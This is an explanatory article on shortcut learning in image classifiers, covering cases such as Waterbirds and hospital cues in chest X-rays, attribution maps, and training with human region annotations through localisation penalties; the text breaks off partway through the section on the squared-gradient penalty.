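# Shortcut learning in image classifiers and training with human region annotations

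## What a shortcut is and how an attribution map can reveal one

An image classifier is a program that assigns a category, such as "horse" or "pneumonia", to a picture. Most classifiers in use are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled example images. Shortcut learning occurs when a network learns to use a cue that happens to accompany the category in those images, such as the grass behind a cow, instead of the object or lesion that people intended it to use. Such a classifier can score well in the laboratory and fail on pictures from elsewhere. In one family of remedies, called region guidance, people mark the relevant or irrelevant part of each image, and the training procedure uses these region annotations to change what the network relies on.

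### How a classifier is trained and tested

A neural network contains a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. It computes one score per category from the pixel values of an image, and a final function turns the scores into probabilities. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the label that a person gave the image and computes a penalty, called the loss. With the common cross-entropy loss, the penalty for one image is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave the correct label. This is about 0.01 when *p* is 0.99 and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. The procedure then changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over the whole collection of images many times. The loss depends only on the label and the probability, regardless of which part of the image the network relied on.

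A large network can memorise its training images, so accuracy on those images is weak evidence that it can classify new ones. Researchers test it instead on a random part of the collection held back from training. This is a matched, or i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed"), test set, because its images come from the same distribution as the training images. Testing on it exposes memorisation, but not an accidental pattern that runs through the whole collection, because that pattern appears in both the training and test images.

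A well-known accidental shortcut appeared in PASCAL VOC, a public image-recognition challenge whose pictures came from the photo site Flickr. Many of the horse pictures carried a copyright tag, so a classifier could identify horses by detecting the tag. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that neither organisers nor participants noticed the tag for years. Researchers call such a classifier a "Clever Hans" predictor, after a Berlin horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to the questioner's posture. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) still cites the horse tags as a precedent for its point that high accuracy does not show how a model reaches its answers.

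### Four nested sets of decision rules

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) gave the field its standard description of the problem in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They treat a trained network as a decision rule, a mapping from images to categories, and sort all such rules into four sets, each contained in the one before. Their example is a toy task in which a network must tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. They trained a three-layer, fully connected network, in which every unit receives input from every unit of the layer below. It easily classified new images with the same arrangement, but it did no better than guessing on a test set where position no longer predicted the shape, because it had learned location.

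The largest set contains every possible rule, including useless ones such as "answer *star* whenever there is a white pixel", which fails because moons have white pixels too. A smaller set within it contains the rules that fit the training images, including those that amount to memorising each picture. Within that, a still smaller set contains the rules that also pass a matched test. In the toy task, at least three rules do: one uses location, one counts white pixels (the moons are smaller than the stars), and one uses shape. The innermost set contains the intended solution, here classification by shape, which keeps working when position or size changes.

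| Rule in the star-and-moon task | Training images | Matched test set | Shifted test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Star" if any pixel is white | fails | fails | fails |
| Memorise each training picture | works | fails | fails |
| Go by location | works | works | fails if positions change |
| Count white pixels | works | works | fails if sizes change |
| Go by shape (intended) | works | works | works |

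A shortcut is a rule that passes the matched test but fails once an accidental regularity changes. The table also shows why one shifted test is rarely enough. Randomising the size of the shapes would reveal the pixel-counting rule but not the location rule.

Geirhos and colleagues note in a footnote that a convolutional network, the usual kind for images, would not have taken the location shortcut in the toy example, because it applies the same small filters at every position. The example is best read as an illustration of the logic behind shortcuts. Several rules fit the training images equally well, so the network could not have learned from the images alone which rule people wanted. Real cases follow the same pattern with other cues. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that did well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on X-rays from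 new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and used each hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions. There are several competing explanations for why training so often settles on such a cue when the intended feature is also present.

What counts as intended depends on the task. A later survey, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), builds its definitions on a list of input features that are relevant to the task. Any correlation in the data between the label and a feature not on that list is spurious, however strong, and it becomes a shortcut when a model bases its decisions on it. The survey also separates correlations that exist in the world, such as ducks spending time on water, from those introduced by how the images were collected, such as the copyright tags. If the task were to classify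 birds by habitat, the water would be the relevant feature, and any correlation between plumage and habitat would be spurious.

The most widely used test of shortcut learning is also based on ducks on water. For *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made a dataset called Waterbirds by pasting photographed birds onto new backgrounds. Each image is labeled waterbird or landbird and has a water or land background, which gives four groups. Most waterbirds in the training set appear on water; only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. They trained a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, in the ordinary way. It classified the training images perfectly and reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images, but only 60.0% on its worst group. The lowest accuracy among the groups is called worst-group accuracy. They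 also tested CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, where the task was to tell blond from dark hair and blond men were rare. Average accuracy there was 94.8%, and worst-group accuracy was 41.1%.

The measure is still used, though it covers only predefined groups. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports an experiment that changed the mix of bird species in the smallest Waterbirds group. On the original images, a training method called PDE had done slightly better than the paper's own method. After the change, PDE's worst-group accuracy fell by about 34.7%.

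### Attribution maps

Test scores can show that something is wrong when the right shifted images exist, but an attribution map can point to the cue itself, sometimes from a single ordinary image. The map scores each location in the image by its contribution to the model's output for one category. People usually view it as a coloured overlay, hence the names "heat map" and "saliency map". If the high scores for "horse" sit on a copyright tag in the corner, the classifier is probably relying on the tag to recognise horses.

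An early demonstration, in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), used a deliberately flawed classifier. Researchers trained a simple model to separate wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, hand-picked so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the model predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. Participants first judged the model from ten predictions without explanations, including one misclassified wolf and one misclassified husky. Their trust in it dropped substantially after they saw explanations that highlighted the snow. The sample was small, and because the shortcut was planted, the experiment could not show how often people would find one they had no reason to suspect.

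If a model's score were a weighted sum of pixel values, each weight would measure how much its pixel matters. Deep networks are not weighted sums, so each method for computing an attribution map uses a substitute for those weights.

The simplest attribution map is the *input gradient*. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) approximated the network near a given image by a linear function, whose weights are the derivatives of the category score with respect to each pixel. One backward pass computes all of these derivatives. A large derivative means that a small change to that pixel would strongly affect the score.

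*Input times gradient* multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) explains the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. A pixel whose value is zero therefore gets zero attribution, however steep its derivative.

Both methods fail where the network's response has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example: a function that rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At *x* = 2 the derivative is zero, so the gradient assigns *x* no importance, although *x* is the only reason that the output is 1. Their remedy, *integrated gradients*, starts from a neutral baseline image *x′*, usually all black, and adds up the gradients along the straight line from there to the real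 image:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the slope is 1 for half of the path and 0 for the rest, so the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the change in output. For any image, the scores over all pixels sum to the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline. The method requires 20 to 300 gradient computations per image instead of one.

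*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, which are small grids that record where in the image each learned pattern occurs. It weights each grid by the average gradient of the category score with respect to the grid's values, adds the grids up and keeps only the positive values. The resulting map separates categories well but is coarse, with 14 × 14 cells for the networks used in the paper.

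Selvaraju and colleagues also found a shortcut that nobody had planted. They trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on the top 250 search-engine images for each, and it scored only 82% at test time. The maps showed that it relied on face and hairstyle. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The researchers added female doctors and male nurses while keeping the number of images constant. The retrained network scored 90% on a more balanced test set, which supported the explanation suggested by the maps.

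*B-cos networks* build the explanation into the model. In *B-cos Networks* (2022), Böhle, Fritz and Schiele replace the weighted sum in every unit with the length of the input times the *B*th power of the cosine of the angle between input and weights, keeping the cosine's sign. With *B* = 2, a unit whose weights lie at 60 degrees to the input gives a quarter of its maximum output, compared with half for an ordinary weighted sum. Training therefore pushes the weights to line up with patterns that matter for the task. Each layer is still a linear transform that depends on the input, so the layers combine into a single matrix **W**(*x*) and the whole network computes **W**(*x*)*x*. Multiplying the category's row of that matrix by the pixel values, element by element, gives the map. A follow-up, *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023), extended the method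 to transformers, the other main type of image network.

### Marking regions and scoring maps against them

Someone has to mark the right part of an image before we can check whether a map falls on it. A mask assigns a 1 to every pixel that belongs to the object and a 0 to every other pixel, though some methods reverse the convention and mark the irrelevant part with a 1. A bounding box is a rectangle around the object, defined by two opposite corners. Drawing a box takes much less work, but the box also includes some background, such as the pond around a heron. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (Rao, Böhle and colleagues, 2023) uses boxes to reduce cost, and takes the union of the boxes when several objects of one category appear.

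Papers repeatedly use two scores to measure how well an attribution map agrees with an annotated region. One of them, intersection over union (IoU), keeps only the map locations with values above a threshold, then divides the area they share with the annotation by the total area the two cover together. The result depends on the threshold, which Rao and colleagues choose using images set aside for that purpose.

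The EPG score, from "energy-based pointing game", needs no threshold. In the original pointing game a map scored a hit if its single highest point fell inside the box. *Score-CAM* (2019) replaced this with the share of the whole map that falls inside, and Rao and colleagues write the score as

$$\text{EPG} = \frac{\sum_{h,w} M_{hw}\,A^{+}_{hw}}{\sum_{h,w} A^{+}_{hw}}$$

where *M* is 1 inside the annotated region and 0 outside, and *A*⁺ is the attribution map with its negative values set to zero. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

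EPG and IoU can give very different scores for the same map. Suppose an image has 16 cells with a box over 4 of them, and the map has values of 6 and 2 on two cells inside the box, 2 on one cell outside it, and zero elsewhere. The EPG score is 8/10 = 0.8. With a threshold of 1, three cells remain, two of them in the box, so the union covers five cells and IoU is 0.4. With a threshold of 3, only one cell remains and IoU drops to 0.25. Leaving parts of the box empty lowers IoU but not EPG, which matters when the box contains background that the model should ignore.

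Large objects, however, inflate EPG. A map spread evenly over the 16 cells would score 0.25, but the same even spread would score close to 1 if the object nearly filled the image. The experiment in *Score-CAM* excluded images where the object took up more than half of the picture. A review, *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), lists EPG among the measures often used to compare explanation methods.

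### Plausible and faithful explanations

A high EPG score means that a map agrees with a person's mark, but the map may still describe the model incorrectly. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on separating plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. They wrote about language systems, but the same distinction applies to image classifiers.

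Suppose a classifier labels a duck a waterbird purely because of the water around it. An attribution map that highlights the water is faithful and would help someone find the shortcut, even though it is implausible and fails on EPG. A map that highlights the duck is plausible and gets an excellent EPG score, but it is unfaithful and would not help anyone find the shortcut.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgement or human labels, because people who already understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. By that argument, IoU and EPG measure plausibility. A low score is also ambiguous. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that it may come from a bad model or a bad attribution method, and that surroundings can be fair evidence, as with the leaf under a cabbage butterfly. Jacovi and Goldberg also warn that the faithfulness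 of models with built-in explanations is a claim to verify like any other. The claim is better supported for B-cos networks than for most, since their map comes from the matrix that produces the output, but a person can still misread the map even though the arithmetic is exact.

The aim of region guidance is usually described as making a model "right for the right reasons", a phrase that entered this literature as the title of a paper by Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017). *Right for the Right Reasons* calls a model accurate if most of its predictions are correct, and right for the right reasons only if the rules it has learned also generalise well and conform to what experts know about the problem. One of its examples is a model built to set priorities among pneumonia patients, which had learned that asthma lowers the risk of readmission. The records did show this, because hospitals had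 given asthmatic patients better care. Using the rule to decide who gets care would have put those patients in danger.

Ross and colleagues also built an image test, Decoy MNIST, by adding a small grey square to a random corner of each image in a standard set of handwritten digits. The square's shade encoded the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Their network scored 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test images, compared with 98% and 96% on the digits without squares. Input gradients showed that the network was using the square. Training it with a penalty on gradients in the marked area overcame the problem. Six years later, Rao and colleagues observed that most tests of guidance had still used simple or synthetic data.

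Ross and colleagues justify the penalty by arguing that if explanations faithfully describe a model's behaviour, then forcing them to match expert knowledge should bring the behaviour closer to that knowledge too. When the explanations are not faithful, training can improve the map without removing the shortcut.

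## Why training settles on shortcuts

A classifier can learn a shortcut only if some irrelevant feature of its training images predicts the label. Such features are common, because photographs and scans record much more than the object of interest. Training increases a network's reliance on any feature that lowers the loss, whether or not people consider it relevant. When several features could lower the loss, networks trained by gradient descent tend to rely on those easiest to extract from the pixels.

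### Regularities in the training images

Many shortcuts come from ordinary facts about the world. Cows usually stand on grass, so a network that detects grass will label most cow pictures correctly. Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that misclassify a cow on a beach, and one that labelled a green hillside without animals as a herd of grazing sheep. Collecting more pictures in the same way does not help, since the new pictures show cows on grass too. Geirhos and colleagues note that even very large and varied datasets contain systematic biases of this kind.

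Other regularities come from the way people collect the images. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* traces these to measurement errors and to selection bias, meaning the images are not a random sample of the world. A few are deliberate. An attacker can poison a dataset by adding a pattern that predicts a label, and developers can plant a similar pattern as a watermark to prove a model is theirs.

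### What the training objective rewards

Because the loss depends only on the label and the predicted probability, a network does not have to learn what a typical cow looks like or how its parts fit together. This is one reason networks often classify animals by texture and ignore shape.

A small example shows how strong the incentive can be. Let the label *y* be +1 or −1, with both equally common. The network receives two numbers, one for the object and one for the background. The object feature is *y* plus Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so its sign usually matches *y*. The background feature equals *y* in 95% of training images and −*y* in the rest, independently of the noise.

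The most accurate rule adds up the evidence from both features, measured as log-odds (the logarithm of how much more probable an observation is under one label than under the other). For the object feature, this works out as 2 × object. For the background it is ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.94, with the sign of the background. The best rule therefore predicts +1 whenever

$$2 \times \text{object} + 2.94 \times \text{background} > 0$$

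For an image with *y* = +1, if the background matches, the object feature only has to exceed −1.47, which happens 99.3% of the time. If the background doesn't match, it has to exceed +1.47, which happens 32% of the time. On a test set with the same 95% match rate as the training set, the rule is right in 0.95 × 99.3% + 0.05 × 32% ≈ 96% of cases.

| Rule | Matched test set | Random backgrounds | Reversed backgrounds |
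|---|---|---|---|
| Object only | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Background only | 95% | 50% | 0% |
| 2 × object + 2.94 × background | 96% | 66% | 32% |

Ignoring the background lowers accuracy on the matched test set by 12 percentage points, so a developer who compared models by matched accuracy would reject the only rule that works everywhere. Better optimisation would not help, because the combined rule also gives the lowest possible average cross-entropy loss, and a network with enough data and training time would approach it.

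As in the star-and-moon task, the labels do not show which feature people intended the classifier to use, and here the background alone predicts the label even better than the intended feature does. Information about the intended feature has to come from another source, such as images in which the background does not match the label, or a person who marks the object.

The noisier the object feature, the stronger the incentive to use the background. If the noise had a standard deviation of 0.25 instead of 1, the object feature's weight in the best rule would rise from 2 to 32, and the rule would classify more than 99.9% of images correctly even with the backgrounds reversed. The example therefore explains shortcuts in tasks where the intended evidence is ambiguous, such as faint signs of disease on an X-ray, but not why networks rely on the water in Waterbirds, where the bird is enough to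 determine the label.

### Simplicity bias

One explanation is that networks learn simple features and leave complex ones unused. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, illustrate this with the task of telling white swans from bears. Colour alone separates the two, except for polar bears, and requires a much simpler rule than shape does.

To test this, they defined a feature's simplicity as the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best accuracy from that feature alone. A *linear* feature needs one piece, because negative values mean one class and positive values the other. In a *5-slab* feature, the two classes alternate in five bands along the number line, so the boundary needs four pieces. Their synthetic datasets combined one simple feature with many complex ones, and each feature alone predicted the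 label perfectly. After training, they shuffled single features or groups of features across the test examples. If the predictions didn't change, the network was not using the shuffled features.

Shah and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 2,000 units on data with one linear feature and 249 complex ones. Its accuracy dropped to chance when they shuffled the linear feature, but didn't change when they shuffled all 249 complex features at once. The networks could learn the complex features, since they reached 100% accuracy when the team removed the linear feature from the data.

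They found the same pattern in images. Each picture had a handwritten digit at the top and a small CIFAR-10 photograph at the bottom, with a zero always above a car and a one always above a truck. Four standard convolutional networks, including ResNet-50, relied entirely on the digit. Shuffling the photographs had no effect, although one of the networks, GoogLeNet, could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it had only the photographs.

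Networks can rely on a simple feature even when more complex features predict the label better. In another synthetic dataset, the linear feature allowed at most 95% accuracy, while each of the complex features allowed 100%. Networks trained with all of these features available scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on a matched test set, and fell to chance when Shah and colleagues shuffled the linear feature. No combination of learning rates and other training settings they tried avoided this. On their datasets, combining several independently trained networks did not help, nor did adversarial training, which trains a network on deliberately perturbed inputs.

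Shah and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer shows this simplicity bias on a simplified version of their data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, noted that earlier demonstrations used semi-synthetic data because the field had no general definition of a feature. They gave a rigorous definition of simplicity bias for networks with one hidden layer and showed that these networks have it. The link to natural photographs remains a hypothesis. Shah and colleagues assume that real shortcuts such as backgrounds are simple by their definition, but they did not measure the simplicity of any real background.

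### Shortcuts when the intended feature is simple and sufficient

Simplicity bias explains a shortcut only when the shortcut is simpler than the intended feature. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, asked why classifiers use the background even when it is no simpler than the object. In the tasks they studied, the object predicts the label perfectly, a straight boundary can separate the classes, and the background takes only two values and predicts the label imperfectly.

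The smallest dataset of this type has four points, with the object and the background each at +1 or −1 and the label equal to the object. A max-margin classifier, which places a straight boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples of each class, gives the background a weight of zero here, no matter how often the background agrees with the label. But the same classifier failed on real images when Nagarajan and colleagues tested it on handwritten digits. They divided the digits into two classes, converted each image into a long list of random features so that a straight boundary could separate the classes, and added a two-valued "background colour". As they strengthened the correlation between colour and class in the training set, accuracy on images with reversed colours fell steadily.

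Nagarajan and colleagues explain the difference by what they call a *geometric skew*. A max-margin classifier finds the smallest weights that give every training image a score of at least 1 on the correct side. They observed that these weights have to be larger when there are more images, perhaps because a bigger collection includes more unusual ones. Suppose that most cows stand on grass and a few on sand. A classifier that ignores the background needs large weights to fit all the cows by their shape, while one that uses the background for the majority can use smaller shape weights, because they only have to fit the few exceptions. The second classifier has smaller weights in total, so max-margin training selects it.

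Let *r* be the size of the weights needed to fit only the exceptions, divided by the size needed to fit every image, in both cases without using the background. When the background takes the values +1 and −1, its weight *w* satisfies

$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1$$

If *r* is 0.01, the background's weight is at least 0.8. Reversing the background then lowers an image's score by at least 1.6, which is enough to misclassify any image whose score was 1. If the exceptions are as hard to fit as the whole collection, *r* is 1, the upper limit on the background's weight is zero, and the classifier ignores the background.

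A *statistical skew* comes from stopping training after a finite time, and it affects even the four-point dataset. At the start of training, every image influences the weights about equally. If a fraction *p* of the images have a matching background, the background's weight grows in proportion to 2*p* − 1, which is 0.9 when *p* is 95%. Further training would eventually remove this weight, but slowly, because the updates shrink as the loss falls. The background's influence relative to the object's declines in proportion to 1/ln *t*, where *t* is the training time, so halving the influence left after 1,000 steps would take about a million steps.

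Nagarajan and colleagues isolated this second effect with duplicated images. They made two copies of each image, one with a cue that matched the label and one with a cue that contradicted it. For a comparison dataset, they repeated the matching copies until there were ten for every contradicting one. Repeating an image adds no new point to the dataset, so the geometry stayed the same. A fully connected network on digits and a ResNet on CIFAR-10 both relied more on the cue when trained on the ten-to-one version. By the same reasoning, balancing a dataset by repeating the rare images removes the statistical skew but not the geometric one.

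Their proofs cover linear classifiers, and they apply the geometric argument to deep networks only informally. Still, when they added a line to CIFAR-10 images and made its colour correlate with the class only in training, a ResNet lost at least about 10% in accuracy on test images where the correlation had changed. In another experiment, they trained a classifier on images of cats and dogs, most with a bluish tint and a few with a greenish one. The tint did not correlate with the animal, but accuracy fell by at least about 20% when all test images were greenish. Nagarajan and colleagues conclude that no single mechanism explains reliance on spurious features, even in very simple tasks, so a single remedy may not be enough.

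### Predictivity and availability

Simplicity is only one thing that makes a feature easy to use. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the broader term *availability* for how easily a model can extract a feature from the input, and separated it from *predictivity*, the share of training examples in which the feature indicates the correct label.

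The researchers generated data from two hidden numbers, a core feature and a shortcut. The core feature had a predictivity of 90%, and the shortcut's was the same or lower. They spread each number over an input with 100 dimensions. To make the shortcut more available, they multiplied its signal by a larger factor. They also tried hiding the core feature behind additional nonlinear transformations.

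Because the two features were correlated, even a statistically optimal classifier would have relied on the shortcut to some extent. Hermann and colleagues therefore measured *shortcut bias*, the model's reliance on the shortcut minus the optimal classifier's reliance on it. It runs from −1 to +1, and zero means that the model relies on the shortcut exactly as much as the optimal classifier does. The combined rule in the object-and-background example has zero shortcut bias, although it fails on reversed backgrounds.

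When the two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. If the difference in availability was large enough, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was the worse predictor. In one set of tests, where the shortcut had a predictivity of 85% and a signal 64 times as strong as the core feature's, the bias grew with the number of layers. Linear models showed little bias, but a single hidden layer with a standard nonlinear function was enough to produce it.

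Theoretical analysis also supports this. For very wide two-layer networks, Hermann and colleagues proved that changing the strength of a feature's signal creates no bias in a linear network, whereas a network with ReLU units, which set negative values to zero, is always biased towards the more available of two equally predictive features. The proof depends on several approximations. The result is consistent with the failures of linear classifiers that Nagarajan and colleagues found, because those failures came from the number of exceptions in the data, not the strength of the signal.

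In images, a feature's availability can depend simply on its size. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square on each image and encoded one of the two features in the colour of each shape. A ResNet-18 relied more on the colour of the larger shape, even when it predicted the label less reliably. Backgrounds usually fill more of a photograph than the object does, which may partly explain why networks use them so readily.

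They tested this on pictures from Waterbirds, keeping the bird 99% predictive of the label while varying how predictive the background was. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds in the "wrong" place fell sharply, much more than a statistically optimal classifier's would have. Making the birds larger, removing patches of background or taking the colour out of the background all raised accuracy on these images. The bird was equally predictive throughout, so predictivity alone cannot explain these gains.

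### Hospital shortcuts in chest X-rays

The pneumonia classifier mentioned earlier comes from *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

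A network trained to detect pneumonia on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH together reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two sources, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. AUC is the probability that the model gives a random image with pneumonia a higher score than a random image without it, so chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The 0.931 was also misleading, because the same network scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. Most of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and most of the images without pneumonia came from the NIH, so a model could rank the mixture well by recognising the hospital. A rule that ranked images only by their hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861 on the mixture.

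A network trained to recognise the hospital correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. The metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right was a strong cue, but other parts of the image also revealed the source. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. They suspect that differences in scanning, processing and image compression explain this. Masking the token would leave these other cues in place.

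To test whether networks exploit a difference in disease rates between two hospitals, researchers built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Pneumonia affected 5% of patients in every set, and only its distribution between the hospitals changed.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
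| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

Only the training set with equal rates gave about the same result inside and outside the training hospitals. The more the rates differed, the better the network appeared to be in the matched test. The Indiana figures are imprecise because that collection contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, and the uncertainty ranges for the best and worst figures overlap. The gap between the two columns is much clearer. The journal version, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), describes the network as a reproduction of CheXNet, a published pneumonia detector, so the problem was not limited to a model designed to fail.

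A model trained and used in a single hospital can still learn shortcuts. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the pneumonia rate was 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department.

COVID-19 detection is an even clearer case. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, noticed that many published detectors had been trained on one collection of images with COVID-19 and a separate collection without it, so any difference between the two collections predicted the disease perfectly. They reproduced this setup with 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. The resulting networks did well on held-out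 images from the same collections but lost half of their predictive performance on images from Spanish hospitals.

Attribution maps highlighted the lungs in some cases, but often also the left-right markers, arrows and edges of the image. To test these cues, DeGrave and colleagues edited the X-rays. Replacing a marker with one more common in the positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the reverse swap lowered them. These changes were larger than those from swapping random patches of the same size. Simpler models also performed worse on images from outside sources, as did the original networks after the researchers limited the positive Spanish cases to those where a radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

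Some shortcuts can still work on images from another hospital. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both collections, and either might correlate with COVID-19 in both. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of the disease, and that good results on outside images do not prove that a model isn't using a shortcut.

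### Shortcuts in pretrained networks

Developers usually build an image classifier by starting with a network already trained on a large general collection, often ImageNet's labelled photographs, and then adjusting it to their own task. DeGrave and colleagues expected this to discourage reliance on the peculiarities of a particular set of X-rays, because the network would first learn general image features. Their networks and those of Zech and colleagues were pretrained this way but still learned to use the hospital an X-ray came from as a cue. Hermann and colleagues likewise found that background size and colour influenced ImageNet-pretrained networks on Waterbirds.

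Pretraining may even encourage shortcuts in medical imaging. Zech and colleagues point out that developers often shrink X-rays to 224 × 224 pixels to suit a pretrained network, which they believe can erase fine signs of disease and make the network rely more on other cues.

These results date from 2018 to 2023 and concern image classifiers, so they do not show how strongly newer vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, depend on similar cues. Larger training sets do not remove the ambiguity between intended features and shortcuts. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* warns that careless web scraping can introduce accidental correlations, particularly in large datasets. Pretraining can make the intended feature easier to extract, but if a developer then trains the network further on images where the background also predicts the label, relying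 on either one still lowers the loss.

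## Penalising evidence outside the annotated region

A region annotation shows which evidence people want a classifier to use, but the ordinary loss does not depend on it. The most direct remedy is to add a term that does. During training, the software computes an attribution map for each annotated image and adds a penalty, the localisation loss, when the map disagrees with the annotation. The total loss is

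$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{loc}}$$

where the first term is the usual classification loss, the second is the localisation loss, and the developer chooses the number λ to set the balance between them. With λ = 0, this is ordinary training.

### One training step

A network with three weights is enough to show the arithmetic. It receives one number for the object and one for the background, multiplies them by the weights *u*ₒ = 1 and *u*_b = 2, and adds the results. If the sum is negative, a ReLU unit replaces it with zero. The network then multiplies the result by a third weight, *v* = 1, to get the score *s* for the correct label. The probability of that label is 1/(1 + e^−*s*).

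Suppose both inputs are 1 in a training image. The score is 3, the probability is 0.953 and the cross-entropy loss is 0.049, so ordinary training would change the weights very little. The attribution map here is the input gradient of the score. Its entries are *v* × *u*ₒ = 1 for the object and *v* × *u*_b = 2 for the background. A person has marked the background as irrelevant, so the localisation loss is the square of the background entry, 2² = 4. With λ = 0.1, the total loss is 0.049 + 0.4 = 0.449.

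The software then differentiates this total with respect to each weight and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. With a step size of 0.1, *u*_b falls from 2 to 1.965, *v* falls from 1 to 0.934, and *u*ₒ rises slightly to 1.005. The background's gradient drops by about 8%, but the object's also drops by about 6%, because both inputs pass through *v*. In later steps, the classification loss has to restore the object's influence. Nearly all weights in a deep network are shared in this way, so a large λ can make the network rely less on the object as well as on the shortcut.

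The map has to be differentiable because training updates each weight according to how the penalty changes with that weight. Input gradients, Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and B-cos maps all meet this requirement. IoU does not work as a loss because it depends on a threshold. A tiny change in the weights usually leaves every location on the same side of the threshold, so the derivative is zero and gives no direction for the update.

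Ordinary training requires one forward pass to compute the output and one backward pass to compute the derivatives for the weights. Penalising a gradient-based map requires an extra backward pass to obtain the map. The software must then differentiate through that pass, keeping the intermediate results in memory. In *Interpretations are Useful*, Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) found that, for a small network on Decoy MNIST, the penalty by Ross and colleagues increased the time for one pass through the data from 4.7 to 11.2 seconds and peak memory from 0.027 to 0.046 gigabytes.

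Images with several labelled objects need more computation, since each category has its own map. Rao and colleagues limit this by picking one category at random for each image in every batch. They also tried computing the map at an intermediate layer, so that the extra backward pass covers only part of the network. This made training 1.7 times faster, and the maps at the input improved by a similar amount. Integrated gradients normally needs many gradient computations per image, so for that method they used a special type of network that gives the exact result in one backward pass.

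The example also shows a limit of gradient penalties. If the ReLU unit is inactive for an image, both entries of the map are zero and the penalty has no effect, even though the unit may respond to the background in another image. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) prove in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* that, for a simpler kind of model, gradient penalties act only locally unless the model is very smooth.

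### The squared-gradient penalty

Ross and colleagues introduced the approach for neural networks in 2017. Their annotation *A* is 1 where a feature should be irrelevant and 0 elsewhere. For image *n*, with pixels *d* and predicted probabilities *ŷ* for the categories *k*, the penalty is

$$\lambda_1 \sum_{d} \left( A_{nd}\, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}} \sum_{k} \log \hat{y}_{nk} \right)^2$$

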